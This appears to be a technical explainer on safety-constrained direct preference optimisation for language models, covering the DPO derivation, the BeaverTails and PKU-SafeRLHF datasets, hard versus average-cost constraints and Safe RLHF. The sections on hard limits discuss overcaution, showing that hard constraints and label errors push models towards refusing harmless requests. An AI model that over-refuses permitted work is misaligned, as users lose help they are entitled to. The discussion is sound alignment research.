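# Safety-constrained direct preference optimisation for language models

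## Preference training, DPO and the data used for safety

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better answer in each pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety-constrained DPO is a family of later methods that also treat certain answers as unacceptable, however helpful they are.

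The second demand is needed because "better" usually means "more helpful", and the more helpful answer is sometimes the harmful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other is fuller and better organised, so it is judged more helpful but less harmless, and a model trained only on the helpfulness judgement learns to answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows a pair from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, in which the refusal is marked as the worse response, and warns that training directly on such pairs would teach a model to comply.

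In two studies, ordinary preference training made the model less safe, though the effect was smaller than the example might suggest. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on example answers and trained another version with plain DPO. They scored both on 2,000 test prompts, using one model for reward (how helpful a response is) and another for cost (how harmful it is, with anything above zero counting as unsafe). The DPO version had a higher average reward, 6.16 against 1.78, but also a higher average cost, 12.45 against 10.63. The increase in cost was small compared with the variation between answers, whose costs had a standard deviation of about 19. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, found a change in the same direction with a different 7B model. Its harmless ratio, the share of test responses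 that a judge rates safe, fell from 45.25% to 36% after DPO on helpfulness preferences. In both studies, the starting model was already far from safe.

### Rewards, preferences and the reference model

In the derivation of DPO, a policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). The reference model, π_ref, is the model that training starts from, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The reward r(x,y) is a number that measures how helpful a response is.

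Nobody observes rewards directly. Annotators only choose between responses, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the choices to the numbers:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. This is harmless for ranking responses but awkward for safety, because a preference between two responses doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

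An RLHF developer fits a reward model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty, which are that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

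### From the objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x), the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

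r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

A toy example shows how the formula applies to a harmful request. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal with probability 60% and a harmful answer with probability 40%, and the reward inferred from annotators' preferences is 1 higher for the harmful answer. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer with probability 64%. With β = 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues use in their experiments, that probability rises to more than 99.9%. When the penalty is this weak, the reference model's higher probability of refusal has very little effect. The formula also never reduces a possible response's probability to zero, because the exponential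 of a finite number is positive, so the optimal policy can still produce any answer that the reference model can.

For real text, Z(x) is out of reach. It sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are already about 10^45 sequences of ten tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling responses and improving the policy in small steps. DPO avoids it with a substitution. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so write out that difference with the expression above:

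r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = [β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + β log Z(x)]

The subscripts w and l mark the winning and the losing response. Both answer the same prompt, and Z depends on the prompt alone, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and disappears. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown π* by the policy in training, π_θ, and asking it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible gives the DPO loss:

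L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) therefore serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. This change of variables loses little generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for every reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry preferences there is a policy whose implicit reward equals it up to an added term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

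The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how people choose, and it also depends on the data. In the original method, the reference model generates both responses and humans compare them. In practice, developers mostly reuse public datasets of responses generated by another model. Where that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise fitting the reference model to the preferred responses before DPO training. In safety data, some of the responses preferred for helpfulness are harmful, so the reference model would start out imitating them.

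### One pair with numbers

Take the serial-killer question again, with A as the refusal and B as the detailed answer. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Suppose that the reference model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −42, and that partway through training the policy gives them −41 and −40. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are:

- for A, 0.1 × (−41 + 40) = −0.1
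- for B, 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2

If the dataset records which answer is more helpful, B is the winner. The gap is 0.3, the policy's implied probability of the recorded choice is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, the gap was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The model has improved on this measure by making B about seven times as likely as it was and A less than half as likely. Including the normalising constant would not change the gap. If β log Z(x) were 5, the rewards would be 4.9 and 5.2, still 0.3 apart.

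If the dataset instead records which answer is safer, A becomes the winner, the gap becomes −0.3 and the loss rises to 0.85. The next training step then raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, the reverse of what the helpfulness label would do. The step is also stronger, because the gradient of the DPO loss is weighted by σ(losing implicit reward − winning implicit reward), which is 0.57 here and 0.43 under the helpfulness label. Pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly therefore count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can make a model's text degenerate.

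The DPO loss is calculated the same way whatever the responses contain. The dataset column that identifies the preferred response alone determines the direction of training, so safety work depends heavily on how that column was produced.

The original DPO results explain why the method spread, but they are too old to show whether it is better than RLHF today. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue. DPO beat RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at controlling sentiment, and matched or improved on it in the other two tasks. Both approaches have changed since. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts many DPO variants into four branches and lists several newer reinforcement learning algorithms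 that drop one of PPO's compute-heavy components.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Most studies of safety-constrained DPO use a group of datasets from Peking University. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took questions that red-teamers had written to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, and generated several responses to each with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. The smaller release, BeaverTails-30k, contains 30,207 question–answer pairs from 7,774 prompts. About three quarters of the prompts have three responses and most of the rest have six.

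Annotators first checked each question together with its answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The instructions separated the two criteria. Ji and colleagues note that accurate step-by-step directions for making methamphetamine would count as both helpful and extremely harmful. The harmlessness ranking, but not the helpfulness ranking, had to place every safe response above every unsafe one.

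Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Those rates are still low for a choice between two options, where random answers would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was higher on the yes-or-no safety label. In the larger BeaverTails release, where each question–answer pair received more than three annotations on average, crowdworkers agreed on the label 81.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness. A method that relies on the label is therefore using the most dependable part of the data, although in the 30k release only one crowdworker judged each answer.

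The usual benchmark for the methods themselves is PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Kim and colleagues train and test on it, following several earlier papers, and *BSO* (2026), a more recent method, does the same. Each entry contains:

- a prompt x and two responses
- a mark for the more helpful response
- a mark for the safer response
- a safety label h for each response, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe

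The two marks can disagree, and neither records whether each response is harmful, as the labels do. If both responses give instructions for a crime, the vaguer one is marked "safer", but both are labelled harmful (h = 1).

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later and much larger dataset with nearly the same name, so results on the two are not interchangeable. It has 166,800 preference pairs over 44,600 prompts, annotated by people and AI together, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. The plain label h discards the severity levels, so a mildly insulting answer and a plan for mass harm are both labelled 1.

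### How many pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer

The labels sort pairs into safe–safe, unsafe–unsafe and mixed (exactly one response is unsafe). The proportions matter because mixed pairs show the difference between acceptable and unacceptable responses most clearly. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding safe–safe and unsafe–unsafe pairs made a safety reward model worse on its test set, since the two responses in such pairs often differ little in safety.

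No published breakdown of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K by pair type seems to exist, though anyone with the dataset could compute one. Related releases give a rough idea. In BeaverTails-30k, 42.7% of individual responses are safe, so random pairing would make 49% of pairs mixed, with one safe response and one unsafe. The true share is probably lower, because responses to the same prompt tend to be safe or unsafe together. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* counts 51,166 mixed pairs in a PKU-SafeRLHF release of over 300,000, or at most about 17%. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini judged 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and rated 82.2% of the "chosen" responses and 97.9% of the "rejected" ones unsafe. By these ratings, only 16.0% of pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

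| Data | Judge of safety | Safe–safe | Mixed | Unsafe–unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k, if responses were paired at random | Crowdworkers | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 16% | 82% |

The two rows differ in their prompts, responses and judge, and GPT-4o-mini may be stricter than the crowdworkers. Neither row should substitute for the 30K benchmark. Together they show that the supply of mixed pairs can vary about threefold between datasets that look alike, so mixed pairs are worth counting before training.

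Figures for how often the more helpful response is the unsafe one are just as hard to find, but there is indirect evidence that it happens often enough to matter. Kim and colleagues ran DPO on helpfulness preferences with and without the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe. The harmless ratio was 36% with those pairs and 48.9% without them. The removed pairs included all those in which both responses were unsafe, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of pairs in which an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one.

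### Plain DPO on safety preferences

Every entry has two preference marks, so the simplest way to make DPO safer is to train on the "safer" mark instead of the "more helpful" one. Kim and colleagues include this as a baseline called DPO-HARMLESS. Calling it "Safe-DPO" would be misleading, because the method contains no safety constraint. It applies the DPO loss above to the "safer" marks and does not use h. When both answers are harmful, it still raises the probability of the less harmful one relative to the other. If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are roughly right, both answers are harmful in most of the pairs in some releases. The method's optimal policy still has the closed form derived earlier, in which a low reward makes a response less likely, but no finite reward reduces its probability to zero.

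In the baseline run, a cost model from the Safe RLHF project judged 76.8% of responses safe, roughly double the 38.6% for DPO trained on helpfulness, but almost a quarter were still unsafe. Helpfulness fell to 1.04 on a scale that puts the SFT model at 0 and helpfulness-trained DPO at 10. SafeDPO, without the hyphen, is a separate method proposed by Kim and colleagues. It does use the safety labels, h, and starts from the requirement that unsafe responses have probability zero. When either name appears in a results table, it is worth checking whether the training used h.

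## Deciding what the safety constraint should say

A developer who wants a safer model has to choose between two kinds of safety constraint before choosing a training method. A hard constraint requires that the policy never produce an unsafe response. An expected-cost constraint requires only that cost, averaged over prompts and responses, stay below a limit. The two constraints have different optimal policies, and under the expected-cost constraint a harmful answer can remain common.

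Both versions use a cost c(x,y) that is above zero when a response is unsafe. In practice, developers estimate this cost with a model fitted to safety data, but the derivations below assume it is known.

### The two problems and their solutions

The hard-constrained problem keeps the RLHF objective and adds a condition on every response:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
subject to c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can produce

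To solve it, Kim and colleagues replace the reward of each unsafe response with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective becomes

π_hard(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · 1[c(x,y) ≤ 0] / Z_safe(x)

The bracketed term is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and Z_safe(x) is the sum over only the safe responses. This is the ordinary RLHF optimum with the unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Resampling from the unconstrained model until a perfect filter found a safe response would give the same distribution. Rescaling is possible only if safe responses have nonzero probability, so Kim and colleagues assume that the reference model gives them a total probability of at least some δ > 0 on every prompt. Only the sign of the cost enters the formula, so the yes-or-no label h contains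 all the safety information required.

The expected-cost problem has the same objective and a weaker condition:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ C

C is the limit, often set at 0. Most earlier work uses this version because it is easier to handle. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the usual reason, which is that the hard version is difficult to solve with a neural network because it covers every possible response. The optimal policy is

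π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

The multiplier λ is zero or positive and sets how much each unit of cost counts against the reward. A harmful response becomes less likely as its cost rises, but a large enough reward can offset this, and the response's probability never reaches zero.

Both conditions depend on where zero lies on the cost scale, which comparisons between responses cannot determine. Safety labels solve the problem by marking which side of zero each response is on. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the new policy to improve on the reference model's average safety score by a margin b, so that a constant added to the cost of every response to a prompt cancels out. The weakness of a margin is that the average cost it allows depends on the reference model. If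 the reference model has an average cost of 10 and b is 9, a policy with an average cost of 1, still above zero, satisfies the constraint.

### One prompt with three possible answers

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that β = 1.

| | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | −1 | −1 | +2 |

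With no constraint, the three weights are 0.3 × e⁰ = 0.300, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.815 and 0.4 × e² = 2.956. They add up to 4.071, so the harmful answer has a probability of 2.956/4.071, or about 0.73.

Now hold the expected cost at 0. If p is the probability of the harmful answer, the expected cost is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is zero or less only when p is at most one third. The unconstrained optimum is well above that, so the best permitted policy sits exactly at p = 1/3. The multiplier follows from the weights. A price of λ multiplies the two safe weights by e^λ and the harmful one by e^(−2λ). For p to be one third, the safe weights together must be twice the harmful weight:

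1.115 · e^λ = 2 × 2.956 · e^(−2λ), so e^(3λ) = 5.30 and λ = 0.56

Under the hard constraint, the harmful answer has probability 0, and the other two answers split the probability in proportion to their weights, 0.300 and 0.815.

| Constraint | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful help | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.65 | 1.18 |
| Expected cost at most 0 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0 |
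| Hard | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | −1 |

The policy in the middle row meets its safety constraint but still gives the harmful answer to one user in three. Each harmful answer adds 2 to the total cost and each safe one subtracts 1, so two safe answers cancel a harmful one. Much of its extra reward over the hard-constrained policy comes from those harmful answers.

A developer could tighten the limit instead of changing the type of constraint. Lowering C to −0.97 cuts the probability of the harmful answer to 1%, with λ at about 1.86. That calculation works because every safe answer here has a cost score of exactly −1. A real cost model gives safe answers a wide range of scores, so a limit on the average score does not determine how often the model gives harmful answers.

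### The multiplier and the dual problem

The multiplier comes from a standard way of turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The Lagrangian subtracts a charge for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E[c(x,y)] − C)

For a fixed λ this is the ordinary RLHF objective with r − λc in place of the reward, plus a constant, which is why the optimal policy has the form given above. The value it reaches is called the dual function, D(λ). Huang and colleagues show that it has a closed form:

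D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp((r(x,y) − λ(c(x,y) − C))/β) ] ]

No policy that meets the limit can score higher than D(λ), whatever λ is. For such a policy, E[c] − C is zero or negative, so subtracting λ(E[c] − C) cannot reduce its score, and D(λ) is the maximum of this penalised score over all policies. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. In the example, D is 1.40 at λ = 0, 1.07 at λ = 0.56 and 1.23 at λ = 1. The best policy that meets the limit also has an objective value of 1.07. Strong duality means that the lowest upper bound equals the best achievable value, as it does here.

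Liu and colleagues derive the slope of D, which is C minus the average cost of the policy that is optimal for the current λ. In the example, the average cost is 1.18 above the limit at λ = 0, so λ should increase, and 0.65 below the limit at λ = 1, so λ should decrease. The best λ also measures how quickly the optimal objective rises as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit from 0 to 0.1 would raise the objective by about 0.05, close to 0.1 × λ.

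Strong duality holds here because the problem is convex. The set of all policies is convex because mixing two probability distributions gives another distribution. Average reward and average cost are linear in the probabilities, and the KL penalty is convex, so subtracting it gives a concave objective with no separate local peaks. Liu and colleagues prove concavity by showing that the second derivative with respect to each response's probability π_i is −β/π_i, which is always negative, and that the mixed derivatives are zero.

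The last assumption is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit. Du and colleagues consider this reasonable in practice because a model that refuses harmful questions would satisfy it, even if it were less helpful. In the example, the limit is 0 and a policy that always refuses has a cost of −1, so the condition holds. If the limit were −1, however, no policy could have a cost below it, and only policies that never give the harmful answer would meet it. This is the hard constraint written as an average. D(λ) would then keep falling towards 0.11 as λ grows without ever reaching it, so no finite λ would give the optimal policy. A hard constraint therefore cannot be imposed by choosing a large but finite λ.

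Slater's condition also limits how high the price can go. Du and colleagues use the bound

λ* ≤ (objective of the optimal policy − objective of the safe policy) / (amount by which the safe policy beats the limit)

If the safe policy always refuses, its objective is −1.20, so the bound is (1.07 + 1.20)/1 = 2.27, about four times the true value of 0.56. For a real model, nobody knows the optimal objective in advance, and Du and colleagues tune the bound as a hyperparameter.

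Training may fail to converge even when the dual problem is correct. Primal–dual methods update the policy and λ in turn, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives an example in which the standard updates may never converge, even though the objective is strongly concave over distributions. Guarantees for these methods generally cover only the average over the whole run. Similarly, Du and colleagues' theorem applies to a model picked at random from all the training rounds, so a developer who releases the last checkpoint has no such guarantee.

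### When the policy is a neural network

Strong duality holds when the policy can be any distribution, but a developer can only adjust the weights of a network. Two networks may each produce a good policy while no setting of the weights produces their mixture. The set of achievable policies is then not convex, and the dual problem can give a bound that no network reaches. Liu and colleagues parameterise their policy by network weights, but their proof differentiates with respect to the response probabilities, so it covers only policies that can be any distribution.

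Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, measure the damage with a quantity called the parameterisation gap, ν. They assume that for any policy there is some setting of the weights that comes within ν of it on every prompt, both in the summed differences between response probabilities and in the size of the KL penalty. They also need a version of Slater's condition for the network itself. Their main results are:

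- The gap between the network's dual value and the best value that the network can achieve lies between 0 and (M + β + Mλ) · ν, where M is the largest size of any reward or constraint score and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit.
- The network's dual value differs from the best value over all distributions by an amount of order ν.
- The policy trained at the network's best multiplier misses the ideal reward and the ideal average safety score by amounts of order √ν.

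If scores can be as large as 20, β is 0.1 and λ is 1, the duality gap is at most about 40ν. Because the bound on the safety error involves a square root, cutting ν by a factor of 100 reduces that bound only by a factor of 10. Zhang and colleagues argue that ν should be small because very large networks can approximate almost any function and aligned models stay close to their reference. That is plausible, but without an estimate of ν the theorem gives no usable number for a particular model. The theorem also applies only to averages, so it places no limit on any single response.

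They checked this more directly by training Alpaca-7B with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with targets of 3 to 9 points of improvement in the average safety score. One version, which computed λ once in advance using the formula for free distributions, tended to fall short of small targets and overshoot large ones. Another, which adjusted λ after each round of training, came closer to all the targets. Because the same cost model guided the training and scored the results, the experiments show that the optimisation worked, but not whether people would find the answers safer.

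Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B with two constraints at once, on harmlessness and humour. The trained models roughly met 14 combinations of targets, but stricter targets reduced the gain in helpfulness. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when the target was an improvement of 0.2 on both constraints, and changed by −0.02 when the target was 1.0 on both.

A language model cannot exactly satisfy a hard constraint that requires unsafe responses to have zero probability. Its output layer gives every token a positive probability, so every response has some chance of appearing. Training can only push the probability of unsafe responses towards zero.

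### The case against averages

The three-answer example has one prompt, but a real average covers many. Suppose that half of all prompts are harmless requests on which every answer costs −1, and the other half are copies of the example. The negative costs on the harmless prompts also offset the cost of harmful answers, so the harmful answer can appear two thirds of the time on the dangerous prompts before the average reaches zero. If harmless prompts make up 60% of the mix, the unconstrained policy already meets the limit, with an average cost of −0.13. The constraint then has no effect, λ is zero, and the harmful answer stays at 73% on the dangerous prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training mix can therefore weaken the safety constraint even if the limit stays the same.

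Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of offsetting can occur in practice. With the limit set at 0, the model they selected as best had an average cost of −0.58, which satisfies the constraint, but the standard deviation was 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of the answers would have a cost above zero and so count as unsafe. The true distribution may be quite different, but an average this close to zero with a spread this wide is compatible with many harmful answers. Liu and colleagues note that their objective emphasises expected cost more than its variance. Kim and colleagues give this as their main reason for returning to the hard constraint, arguing that even small violations may be serious in safety-critical uses.

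Averages have the advantage of taking severity into account. An answer with a cost of 20 uses ten times as much of the budget as one with a cost of 2, whereas both receive the same label h. Lowering the average can also remove some of the worst answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a 5-point improvement, their iterative method reduced the number of responses with safety scores below −20.

### The case against hard limits

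A hard constraint makes the safety label decisive, so its mistakes are decisive too. Suppose that an annotator wrongly marks the safe, helpful answer in the example as unsafe. The only permitted answer is then the refusal, and the optimal policy refuses every time. Now suppose that a cost model makes a comparable mistake and gives the same answer a cost of +0.5 instead of −1. With expected cost held at 0, the policy still gives safe help 28% of the time, against 49% with the correct cost. It also refuses 53% of the time, so the error does damage, but it does not wipe out the useful answer. (Harmful help falls to 19%, because the policy has less credit to spend.)

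If the harmful answer is instead wrongly scored as safe, with a cost below zero, neither constraint restricts anything and the answer's probability returns to 73%. The hard constraint is therefore more fragile only when a safe answer is wrongly scored as harmful. Crowdworkers disagreed over the BeaverTails safety labels often enough for this difference to matter.

This is also why hard limits tend to favour refusal. In the example, the refusal rate rises from 7% without a constraint to 18% under the average limit and 27% under the hard one. The ratio of refusals to safe, helpful answers is the same in all three policies, so refusals become more common only because the probability removed from unsafe answers is shared between the two. If the reference model assigns no probability to safe, helpful answers on a prompt, all of the removed probability goes to refusals. Finding out whether trained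 models refuse too many harmless requests requires tests built for that purpose.

On balance, the hard constraint expresses the goal better when a single harmful answer could do serious damage and the labels are reliable. When harm is mild or a matter of degree, or the labels are noisy, a limit on average harm is easier to defend, as long as the developer also checks how many individual answers are unsafe.

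### Per-prompt, probability and tail-risk limits

Several other constraints lie between limiting an average and imposing a hard constraint, but they are less developed for DPO-style methods. The methods of Liu, Huang, Zhang, Du and their colleagues all limit an average, and SafeDPO starts from the hard constraint. The alternatives still help show what an average leaves out.

A per-prompt limit requires the average cost to stay below C on each prompt. The optimal policy has the same form as before, but each prompt has its own multiplier λ(x). Low costs on harmless prompts can no longer offset high costs on dangerous ones, though safe answers can still offset harmful answers to the same prompt. In the mixture above, the probability of the harmful answer returns to one third, however many harmless prompts the developer adds.

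A limit on the probability of harm also removes that offsetting. It caps the share of unsafe responses at δ, which is an expected-cost constraint with the label h as the cost. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r − λh)/β), so methods for the expected-cost problem can in principle handle it. In the example, δ = 5% gives λ = 3.9 and probabilities of 0.26 for refusal, 0.69 for safe help and 0.05 for harmful help. Setting δ to zero gives the hard constraint. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) argue in *Every Sample Counts* that such a limit treats all violations equally, so the rare failures it permits can be arbitrarily severe.

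A tail-risk limit accounts for severity by constraining the worst cases. It usually uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), such as the average cost of the worst 5% of responses. Under the average limit in the example, the worst 5% are all harmful, so the CVaR is 2. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0 means that no more than a third of that 5% can be harmful, or 1.7% of all responses.

Hounie and colleagues provide the closest experimental comparison, although their method is constrained supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. They minimise the trained model's distance from a helpful but unsafe model, subject to a limit on each training example. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. Each example has its own multiplier. Since these limits may be impossible to satisfy on odd or mislabelled examples, they also test a version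 that can loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening.

One experiment compared per-example limits with a single limit on the average and with a fixed penalty, using a 7B Llama model and safety prompts from BeaverTails. For the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09 with per-example limits, 0.31 with the average limit and 0.32 with the fixed penalty. The per-example model also stayed closest to the helpful model. It refused all the unsafe test prompts and lost 5% on a standard measure of helpfulness, compared with 9% for average limits or other baselines at the same refusal rate. This suggests that stricter constraints need not reduce helpfulness more, perhaps because a single penalty weight large enough to affect the hard prompts is too large for the easy ones. In a separate task, ranking search passages, tightening the average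 limit did not remove the long tail of large violations.

In the same experiments, a cost model judged 96% of the per-example model's responses harmless, against 45% and 47% for SafeDPO at two settings of its safety margin. The SafeDPO figures varied by 20 to 30 points between runs, so they are a poor guide to how the method usually performs. The comparison also favours Hounie and colleagues' method because it trains the model directly to refuse prompts already marked as unsafe, while a SafeDPO model has to learn which kinds of response to avoid from pairs of answers.

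## Constrained RLHF, step by step

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, is the standard way of solving the expected-cost problem with reinforcement learning. One model learns to score helpfulness, r, and another learns to score harm, c. Training then samples answers from the language model and pushes it towards answers with a high value of r − λc, adjusting λ as training proceeds. Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, and named the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. They first wrote safety as a hard constraint, then replaced it with a limit on average harm because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe.

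### Collecting separate judgements

Each round starts with about 5,000 prompts, roughly 1,500 of them unrelated to safety. The model in training generates three to six different responses to each prompt. Crowdworkers follow the BeaverTails procedure, labelling each response for safety and comparing pairs of responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. Six responses to one prompt give 15 pairs.

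Dai and colleagues hired 70 of about 200 candidates as annotators. Each of the 70 had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers in a test. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of each batch and rejected batches with less than 90% agreement. When annotators gave one overall preference instead of two separate ones, agreement in these checks fell below 80%.

The pairs changed as the model became safer. These shares come from the counts that Dai and colleagues published for each round:

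| Round | Pairs | Safe–safe | Mixed | Unsafe–unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,335 | 40.9% | 15.4% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 30,523 | 61.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 33,300 | 83.0% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

Mixed pairs were never common, even though about half of the responses in the first-round pairs were safe. The share of mixed pairs is close to the estimates for the larger PKU-SafeRLHF releases.

### Training the reward model and the cost model

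Both scoring models begin as LLaMA-7B, with the output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. The reward model minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), on the helpfulness pairs.

The cost model needs more than comparisons, because comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Let y_a be the more harmful response in a pair and y_b the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

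L_cost = −E[ log σ(c(x,y_a) − c(x,y_b)) ] − E[ log σ(s_a · c(x,y_a)) + log σ(s_b · c(x,y_b)) ]

The first term is the pairwise loss, which gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. An unsafe response should count as more harmful than this imaginary one and a safe response as less harmful, so the whole loss still follows the Bradley–Terry model.

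Suppose a detailed criminal plan has a cost of 2 and a refusal has a cost of −1. The pairwise loss is 0.05 and the two sign terms add 0.44, for a total loss of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but the refusal now has a cost of 4 when it should be negative, and the total loss rises to 4.07.

An ablation supports this design. Without the sign terms, a cost model trained on first-round data correctly predicted 69.5% of harmlessness preferences and only 55.4% of safety labels. With the sign terms, it correctly predicted 74.5% of preferences and 95.6% of labels. Accuracy on the labels then fell to about 85% in the second and third rounds. About 89% of the responses in the third-round pairs were safe, so on a test set with the same mix, a model that labelled every response safe would do slightly better than the cost model.

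When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's raw output as the cost in one run, harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. The full model's safety labels set the threshold between safe and unsafe, and its comparisons rank responses even when both fall on the same side of that threshold, which gives training a direction there too.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

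PPO improves the policy in small steps. In each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the finished text. Two other networks, called critics, estimate the final reward and cost from the unfinished text. The difference between the actual result and the estimate, called the advantage, shows whether a token turned out better or worse than expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep each step small, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 10% from its value when the response was sampled.

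Safe RLHF computes one PPO objective for reward and another for cost, then combines them:

(reward objective − λ · cost objective) / (1 + λ)

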